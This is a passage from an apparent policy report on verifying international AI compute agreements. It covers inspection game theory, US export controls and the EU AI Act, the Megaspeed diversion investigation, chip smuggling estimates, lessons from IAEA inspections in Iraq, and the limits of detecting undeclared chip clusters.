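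The proposed organisation would use a global network to continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with measurements that operators volunteered. Its inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities, and would visit others if a state requested it or the data showed an anomaly.

Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. States rarely use their right to demand a special inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, and automatic triggers would remove that obstacle. But they would also give operators a definite threshold to stay below, so facilities outside the top group would still need some random visits.

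Inspection staff could be expensive. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and at the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate for worldwide sampling would cost between $19 million and $30 million a year at the treaty bodies' salaries, and at least $116 million at the companies'. That $116 million is about the price of 3,900 H100s, a small number compared with the ten million chips the inspectors would be checking. Many of the checks would not require a senior engineer, since confirming a serial number is much easier than judging whether a training record is genuine.

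Paying more would not solve every staffing problem. The chemical weapons inspectorate limits its staff to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this rule for a loss of expertise. AI inspectors would also need frequent retraining, because the technology changes much faster than chemical weapons have.

Whether the inspection budget grows with the industry matters more than its size. The IAEA's regular budget has risen little faster than inflation since the mid-1980s, while the number of nuclear facilities it inspects has grown. Suppose an AI inspectorate could visit 31 of 100 sites each period. If the number of sites doubled and its budget stayed the same, it would visit under 16% of them, and the detection probability would fall to about 12%. With the payoffs used above, every operator would then gain by violating.

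### How much depends on the payoffs

The 31% figure comes from invented values of G and L. For real operators nobody can measure either number well, and the answer changes a great deal with their ratio:

| Loss if detected, as a multiple of the gain | Detection probability needed | Visits needed if each finds 80% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
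| 0.25 | 80% | 100% |

If the loss is less than a quarter of the gain, even a visit in every period is not enough to deter cheating. A cloud company that could lose its licence over a small illegal contract probably belongs near the top of the table. A government that believes a secret model would give it a decisive advantage over its rivals may fall below the bottom row, and random visits alone are unlikely to deter it.

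Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that inspectors can often estimate payoffs only roughly, or not at all. They look for "robust" strategies, which are best for the inspector whether or not the operator is deterred. The visiting probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 are one example, as they do not depend on the payoffs. But an inspector can use robust strategies only to plan a given number of visits, not to determine whether that number is enough to deter the operator.

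Administrators at the IAEA once hoped to avoid the question by planning inspections around a target detection probability, even for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, because few governments would accept more inspections on the grounds that others thought them more likely to cheat. The treaty could instead base how often inspectors visit a cluster on its size, which would capture part of what the operator could gain by cheating without requiring a judgement about the operator's motives.

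The penalty also has to be credible. If other states punish only half of all detected violations, and an operator that escapes punishment keeps its gain, then with G = 1 and L = 3 a detected operator loses only 1 on average. The visiting rate needed for deterrence rises from 31% to 63%. If the operator is always punished but the inspector detects the violation only after the operator has finished and copied the model, the operator keeps the gain and pays the penalty, and the inspector has to visit in about 42% of periods to deter it.

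False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less rewarding. If a visit wrongly incriminates an honest operator 10% of the time, and the penalty is the same as for a real violation, the visiting rate needed to deter violations rises to about 34%. Honest operators would then lose an average of about 0.1 per period, a tenth of the gain from a successful violation. Investigating alarms before punishing operators keeps this loss small. Avenhaus and Krieger add that when false alarms are unavoidable, an inspector can sometimes secure otherwise impossible compliance by committing to a strategy in advance.

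The models also assume that inspectors report what they find. If a quarter of visits are worthless because the inspector is corrupt or under political pressure, the chance that a visit exposes a violation falls from 80% to 60%, and the visiting rate needed to deter violations rises to 42%. If more than about 69% of visits are worthless, no visiting rate is high enough to deter them.

Even these averages assume that the operator does not know which visits are worthless. An operator that has bribed the only inspector who visits it faces no risk of being caught by inspection, however many honest inspectors work elsewhere. The inspectorate should therefore choose both sites and inspectors at random, and wait as long as possible before telling the operator who is coming.

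## What do current rules require, and how have checks under them worked?

As of December 2026, US export law requires reports on some shipments of AI chips, and the EU's AI Act requires notice of very large training runs. Neither makes operators in general report at fixed intervals which chips they hold and what computation they ran. Inspectors therefore get only parts of the two accounts:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | When |
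|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Suppliers of chips to US-owned recipients in five countries | Parties, product, quantity and computing power | Monthly |
| Same rule | Suppliers to data centres that qualify for an exemption for recommendation software | How the exemption applies | When they use the exemption |
| US rule on chip factories, January 2025 | Chip manufacturers | Advanced chips made for certain designers | Quarterly |
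| US conditions for sales to China, January 2026 | Exporters | Sales totals and the buyer's customer checks | With a licence application |
| EU AI Act | AI developers | Any model whose training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks |

Only the EU rule concerns training compute. The US rules concern chips.

### Renting chips from abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing services did not fall under its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese technology companies now lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to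 Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its position with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China.

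The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) calculates that a data centre would pass the threshold with 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

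For 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A customer renting just under that amount and using it at 40% utilisation could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 39 days, and 10²⁵ FLOP in nearly 13 months. The rule doesn't limit either total because it counts the capacity a data centre makes available, not the computation customers do with it.

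A data centre can also cross the threshold without receiving any chips. Suppose it has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 to Chinese-owned companies. If it rents another 60 to such companies, the total rented to them rises to 12.03 million TPP, which is above the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats this change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. The operator therefore has to keep a running account of how much capacity it rents to these customers, although it does not have to send that account to BIS every month.

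BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system, even if the link is purely digital. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between connected buildings, but a customer could still stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected companies. The audits of cloud customers described earlier have the same gap.

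### What suppliers have to report

Companies keep most of the new paperwork themselves. A chip supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, and must be able to give BIS that information. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough of it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. This gives suppliers a strong incentive to ask questions, but BIS still depends on the supplier's record of what the data centre said about its customers, and the supplier, the data centre and the customers may each have a reason to lie.

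Regular reporting falls under a different part of the rule. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. They don't need one if the recipient is a US company or has a US parent, as long as they report each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its export classification and TPP, the quantity and the date.

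The deadline is much tighter than the nuclear one, so a report on a shipment made on 1 March would be due at the start of April rather than the end. But the list does not include serial numbers, so an inspector could compare the number of chips a company received with the number in its building but could not tell whether they were the same chips. The reports also provide only part of what an inventory check needs, because they record new shipments but not breakages, disposals or a count of the chips on hand.

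The monthly reports also cover the recipients that BIS considers safest. For a foreign-owned company in the same five countries, BIS instead receives a licence application before the chips leave. The application should help BIS stop a suspicious sale, but it describes the buyer's plans for the chips, and an inspector also needs to know what happened to them.

The other reporting duty applies to recommendation software, such as programs that choose products or posts for each user. If a data centre provides computing power only for this purpose, the supplier needs no licence but must file a report with BIS. The exemption does not cover software that generates text, images, audio, video or code. Only this part of the rule depends on the work the chips do, and like any declaration of computing work, it is hard to check. An operator could describe a training run as a recommendation system, and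 the supplier would have difficulty telling the difference from outside.

Courts may strike down part of the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its legal authority to remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. BIS now claims that an older rule already restricted sales of chips to a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power, and it wants companies that broke this older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deals "contestable". Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Until then, there will be little evidence of how well the new rule works.

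### The reports that BIS gave up

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and which BIS never enforced. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different limits on chip imports and controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models. It would also have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is more than twice the new threshold, though the new threshold counts access rather than purchases.

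For chip accounts, the more important loss is the authorisation for data centres introduced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An approved data centre could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to keep inventory logs, report to BIS twice a year and accept visits by US officials. This was the closest US export law had come to the cycle of declaration, record-keeping and inspection described at the beginning. The scheme was voluntary, so an operator with something to hide could have stayed out, and 10,000 chips could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the six months between reports. Even so, the logs would have given inspectors a book inventory to compare with the chips in the building, which they can't get from the monthly reports that now cover US-owned recipients.

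### Chips for China and chips from the factory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows sales of some less advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200. A seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims.

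These conditions differ in how easily anyone can check them. The seller's books are enough to check the 50% cap, and the laboratory can examine the chips directly. But nobody can check from the United States whether a buyer in China is screening its customers. The quantities are large. According to The Korea Times, records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that US chipmakers have approval to sell about 880,000 of their less advanced chips to Chinese buyers. The number delivered may be lower.

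Reports from chip factories could help establish how many chips exist. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), factories presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. One way is to show that the chip's designer is "authorised", meaning that the designer meets certain criteria, though the Bureau has not approved it individually. Manufacturers report quarterly on the chips they make for these designers. These measures are meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering restricted chips through intermediaries. The reports fall short of Shavit's proposed register of every chip because they don't cover all designers or follow a chip after it leaves the factory.

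### Reports on training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test the model and impose fines.

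The developer calculates the training compute itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the estimate can be off by up to 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. This error matters little for the Act's purposes, since a model just above the threshold is much like one just below it, but the earlier calculations showed that it would be a serious problem for an inspector looking for an undeclared run.

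The notification also doesn't include the number of chips the developer has, so it provides only the declared work for a compute balance, once per model and only for the largest models. An inspector could use the Commission's powers to question a figure, but couldn't tell from the notifications if a developer had trained a second model without reporting it.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to report both training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters with a peak rate above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Companies had to give each cluster's location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became a final rule.

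With both sets of figures, BIS could have attempted a rough compute balance for the largest companies. A company that reported a cluster of 100,000 H100s but no training run would have had to explain how it was using the chips, since at 40% utilisation they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The two thresholds excluded almost everyone else. For example, a company with 90,000 H100s would not have reported a cluster.

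### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company in Singapore, was a customer of Nvidia. US authorities are investigating whether it evaded export rules to supply Chinese companies with large numbers of advanced chips. The Commerce and Justice departments described the investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. The sequence of events comes from MeriTalk, a government technology news site, and the listing in the last row comes from The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

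| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce opens an investigation | 2024 | |
| Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records | May 2025 | 4 to 17 months |
| US and Singaporean officials carry out a site check; Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | June 2025 | About 1 month |
| Commerce and Justice publish their joint statement | 17 November 2026 | About 17 months |
| BIS puts Megaspeed and six other firms on its Entity List | 23 November 2026 | 6 days |

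The case took between 23 and 35 months from the start of the investigation to the listing. The exact length is uncertain because the public account gives only the year the investigation began. The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation sometime after June 2025.

The inquiry began when Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Investigators then asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales, which suggests that they did not already have a full list of what Megaspeed had bought. A register in which suppliers reported every shipment would have given investigators that list from the start and shortened the part of the delay spent finding out about the chips.

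The site check in June 2025 was inconclusive. Agents interviewed a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has since said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia never entered the country and passed through it only on paper on their way elsewhere. If so, inspectors could not have counted the chips at the company's premises in Singapore. They would have needed to know which building held the chips and to have permission from the government there.

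Most of the delay came after the visit. A buyer on the Entity List needs a licence for any item under US export control, and BIS will normally refuse one for these seven firms. During the 17 months before the listing, Nvidia's decision applied only to Nvidia. Server builders and resellers had to follow the general export rules, but no published restriction named Megaspeed. As an illustration of scale, 10,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could do about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 17 months at 40% utilisation, though no one has established that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

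More frequent inspections would have done little to shorten this delay. With weekly rather than quarterly visits, inspectors might have found the problem three months sooner, but deciding what to do would still have taken more than a year. In a letter of 15 November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings about national security. Part of the delay may have been justified, because investigators sometimes avoid public action that would alert suspects, and a criminal case needs stronger evidence than a licensing decision. The departments issued the joint statement in reply to their critics, so it is better evidence for the dates than for how well the departments performed.

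Megaspeed is under investigation, Nvidia has stopped selling to it, and BIS has put it on the Entity List, but the alleged diversion has not been established. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the seven firms were or would become involved in diversion, and it named neither the products nor the supposed recipients. Singapore is separately investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about server purchases and whether servers sent to Malaysia went on to another country.

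If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies rented them, every chip might be where the records placed it, and a count could not show whether the rental was a violation. For rentals before November 2026, that depends on BIS's disputed reading of its older rule.

### Who carries out the checks

BIS has export control officers at embassies, who visit foreign buyers to confirm that goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised. Members of Congress put the number of these officers at 11 in early 2026. They cover all goods that BIS controls, of which AI chips are a small part, and they can enter a building in another country only with that country's agreement.

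At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector per year, eleven people who did nothing else could check 11,000 chips a year. Suppose Chinese buyers received all 880,000 approved chips and 758 went missing, about the number of H100s that would cross the November threshold. By the sampling formula, about 3,500 random checks, or a year's work for three and a half inspectors, would have a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip.

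But the calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of serial numbers and the right to see any chip on it, anywhere, at short notice. US officers have neither. They also have to judge companies individually. If the same chips were spread over 100 buyers, and inspectors wanted a 95% chance of noticing that any one buyer had lost 1% of its stock, they would need about 300 checks at each buyer, or 30,000 a year, which would take 30 people. More staff would help, but at present they would spend much of their time finding out where the chips are supposed to be.

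The seller is taking on some of this work. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. It also promised to hire three compliance and security officers and to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. The tool could report on thousands of chips every day, which no team of inspectors could do. Customers who want more chips have a strong reason to accept it.

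How much the requirement will reveal depends on details that Nvidia's announcement leaves open. It covers only "some" data centres, and if Nvidia chooses them for commercial convenience, it could leave out the ones most likely to divert chips. Nvidia would also be collecting evidence against its own customers, which gives it a reason not to look too closely. A regulator could reduce that problem by receiving the data directly and choosing the sites itself.

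The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The bill had apparently not become law by the end of November 2026, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. For now, tracking depends on Nvidia's policy, which the company can change.

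Governments that host the data centres may be able to learn more than the United States can. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia can compare the first figure with its own customs records and the second with the electricity company's meters. It could also notice a large mismatch between the two figures. The plan has yet to show results, and Malaysia earns money from the industry it would be checking. But the November rule gives it a reason to check carefully, because BIS can restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion.

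### What these cases reveal about detection rates

A regulator can't calculate a detection probability from these records, because that requires knowing how many violations took place, including those that nobody noticed. If investigators exposed five diversions in a year, the public record would look the same whether they had caught 83% of six diversions or 10% of 50.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. US prosecutors broke up an alleged smuggling ring in Texas in 2025 and brought the Super Micro case in 2026, and both involved sums large enough and methods conspicuous enough to attract attention. A careful operator moving 50 chips a month would probably not be among the known cases.

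Counting end-use checks would not solve this, even if BIS published the results for AI chips, because officers visit buyers they have some reason to doubt. If they found problems at 20 of 100 such sites, the buyers they didn't visit might be much more honest, or better at hiding what they do. A random sample of exported chips, like the one described earlier for return requests, would be far more informative, and inspectors could compare results from year to year.

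A second unknown is how often inspectors recognise violations at the sites they visit. BIS could measure this by arranging for a few cooperative companies to hide dummy chips or false entries, then sending inspectors who did not know about the test. If the inspectors found 24 of 30, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 80%, the figure assumed in the inspection games above. The true rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 92%.

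The cases offer better evidence about delay, because investigators can date each step. But any average would understate the delay, because it would leave out violations that have gone unnoticed for years. Megaspeed may not belong in the average. If the allegations turn out to be false, the case will be a false alarm, and the 17 months will be the time an innocent company spent under suspicion.

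## What can accounts of declared sites miss?

Accounts of declared sites can miss any chip that was never recorded in them. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, inspectors can confirm that the right chips are at a site only if they have a record of which chips should be there. If a smuggler delivers a chip straight to an unlisted building, every account still balances, as it did when 5,000 chips were left out of the first declaration in the earlier example. In 1991, nuclear inspectors discovered that a state could do a great deal outside its declared accounts.

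### Iraq before 1991

IAEA inspectors used to visit Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), they saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated about secret work elsewhere, but the agency had no hard information.

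After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council told the IAEA to inspect any suspected nuclear site in Iraq. The first team arrived in May 1991 and soon located most of the material that the agency had been monitoring before the war. Iraqi staff showed the inspectors where they had buried some of it in farmland during the bombing. Iraq's account of its declared material was fairly accurate. But at Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed an electricity supply far too large for that purpose.

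Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left. These were magnets for enriching uranium. A second team traced the magnets to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team later arrived unannounced at another camp and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment away.

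On 7 July, Iraq admitted to several enrichment projects and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, estimates that the secret programme employed about 20,000 people and cost $10 billion to $15 billion. More frequent visits to the two reactors would not have revealed it.

### Assessing a whole state

The IAEA's agreements with states had always covered undeclared material, but inspectors had judged each declared facility by itself and had not searched for others. Between 1991 and 1993, member states confirmed the agency's duty to verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the model for an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places.

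The IAEA also began to assess each state as a whole. Its *Development of a Safeguards approach* describes how analysts work out the plausible ways a state could acquire weapons material, set objectives for detecting the steps along each path, and choose inspection measures to meet those objectives. The agency has been introducing these customised plans since 2014, according to a paper from NTI, a nuclear security organisation.

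For AI chips, the paths would include smuggling, diversion from declared sites and production in a secret factory. Applying the method to chips assumes that analysts can list all the important paths, which may be harder because thousands of companies buy and resell chips.

The IAEA often cannot conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, even when the state has both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Of the 137 states that had both in 2024, the IAEA reached that conclusion for 75. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material was in peaceful use. An AI inspectorate could usefully report its findings in the same two grades.

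Both grades depend on access. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but in 2026 the agency reported that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant held nuclear material (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

### Chips smuggled into China

Under a treaty that included China, smuggled chips would be one of the largest uncertainties in the first inventory. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of 660,000 H100s (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate would be about a third of all China's AI computing power, and the upper bound would be more than half.

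Epoch blends two estimates. The first starts from chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of these come from the Super Micro case and from the gap between the chips Megaspeed imported and those Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

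Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling up detected smuggling to estimate the total. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did arrive, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 800,000 at 25% and two million at 10%.

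The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are very wide and the two sets of evidence share some cases. Averaging the two produces a narrower range than either method alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent.

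Later reports give higher figures. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that to about 1.5 million chips if they were all B200s. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* attributes an estimate of about two million chips to Epoch, well above the range in Epoch's April report, and does not explain the difference.

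An inventory lists chips rather than H100-equivalents, and Epoch's estimate of the number of smuggled chips ranges from 211,000 to 1.09 million, with a median of 466,000. Suppose China declared 250,000 smuggled chips. An inspector could not reject this figure, because it lies within the range. But if the median were correct, 216,000 chips would be missing from the account. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, the missing chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks at 40% utilisation.

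Ordinary bookkeeping mistakes can cause errors of the same size. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Epoch found it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it had not subtracted them from its "other" category. Correcting this removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of its estimated world total. A treaty body with access to company records should do better than researchers using public data, but it would still have to avoid double counting.

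### Finding undeclared chips

An inspector could keep an account for the whole country alongside the accounts for each site:

chips still to find = chips supplied − chips declared − chips destroyed

Production records would improve the first figure. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. Inspectors at these plants could count new chips accurately, but they could not find chips that left the factory years ago.

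To find chips at undeclared sites, inspectors would need sales records. Epoch used public information to trace about 78% of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further tracing would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and each sale that investigators trace lowers it.

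Customs records can reveal a possible smuggling route. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons. The inspector would not learn any serial numbers from the gap, but could raise the estimate of chips supplied to China and ask Malaysia for the shipping records.

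Searching for records that name the chips finds much less, since smugglers have little reason to describe their cargo accurately. C4ADS, a US non-profit, studied three routes and identified only $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through one of them, Southeast Asia, between 2022 and 2025 (Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*).

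An inspector could also estimate a country's stock from the work its chips do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used this method to estimate that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, close to a colleague's separate estimate of 2.7 million based on chip supply. But it assumed that 20% of the chips were working at any given moment. The same workload would imply 5.6 million if the share were 10%, the low end of the article's range, or 1.9 million if it were 30%, the high end. The method is too imprecise to reveal even a large undeclared cluster.

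Satellites and power records can help find the buildings. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, they work much better for large sites:

| H100-equivalents | Power needed | Cooling equipment outside | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
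| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. *How to Catch a GPU* cautions that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the test. According to the paper, inspectors could not rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

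A heavy, constant electrical load can expose a building, as it did at Tarmiya, but cryptocurrency mines and smelters have similar loads. An operator could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Inspectors who find a suspicious building still have to go inside before they can add any chips to the account.

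Spies and whistleblowers can reveal sites that look ordinary from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests protecting whistleblowers across borders and cites the US securities regulator's reporting programme as a precedent. A tip can give inspectors an address, but they need the right to go there immediately, since three days were enough to empty a camp in Iraq.

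For undeclared chips inside declared data centres, Baker suggests adding cameras to the room searches described earlier.

Published AI models provide a newer kind of evidence. Will DePue of the research group Unemployment Labs analysed the weights of several leading Chinese models and found signs that developers had trained them on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, according to Fernholz. This method can show which type of chip a developer used, but not how many or where. The developers may have rented the chips in another country, so the finding would not justify adding chips to China's account. The method also does not work on a model that its developer keeps secret.

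### When fewer chips are enough

Many schemes exempt small clusters to reduce paperwork for their owners. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, exempts sets of up to 16 H100s. If 100 owners with 15 H100s each worked together, their 1,500 chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 days at 40% utilisation. Under the draft, their chips would count as a single cluster because they share a job, but someone would first have to discover that the owners were cooperating.

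Such a group would have to train a model over ordinary internet connections. Chips in one building normally exchange results every few seconds. Separate sites can reduce this traffic by each training a copy of the model and combining the copies only occasionally. A model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can send in eight minutes. Sending it after every training step would be far too slow, but sending it once a day would take less than 1% of the time.

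The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the group may need more computation to get an equally good model. If it wasted half its computation, the run would take 39 days instead of 19, which would still be practical. Training over thousands of consumer devices would be a more serious problem. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it would undermine the methods that monitor AI chips if it worked well.

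Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a forbidden project needs. *How to Catch a GPU* gives this as a reason why compute limits will have to fall over time, but does not estimate how fast. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a project that once needed 10,000 chips for a given number of days would need 1,250 of the same chips after three years. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If both rates held for three years, a 10 MW project would then need only about 0.3 MW. According to the table above, a 10 MW building is conspicuous, but satellites could hardly distinguish a 0.3 MW building from its neighbours.

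A treaty with a fixed FLOP limit would therefore permit more capable models every year. Lowering the limit would prevent this, but inspectors would then have to search for much smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

Old inventory errors would also matter more. A thousand undeclared chips need about 289 days to do 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. After three years of the assumed progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 36 days.

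### Large projects still leave traces

Supporters of chip accounting can reply that a large secret project still needs people to sell it chips, connect its power and run the building, and any of them might talk. A hundred thousand H100s would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each and use as much electricity as a small city. *How to Catch a GPU* also says that a facility of this size would be difficult to conceal.

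Iraq is evidence both for and against this reply. The IAEA failed for years to detect a programme with 20,000 staff, so size alone does not guarantee discovery. But the agency was not searching for undeclared sites then. Once it began to, with intelligence from governments, Iraq admitted the programme less than eight weeks after the first inspection. Those inspectors also had the Security Council's backing in a country that had just lost a war, and an AI inspectorate could not count on such advantages.

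The reply is convincing for projects that need 100,000 chips but much weaker for those that need 1,000, because 1,000 chips could fit in an ordinary commercial building with a small staff.

### How much better inspections of declared sites can help

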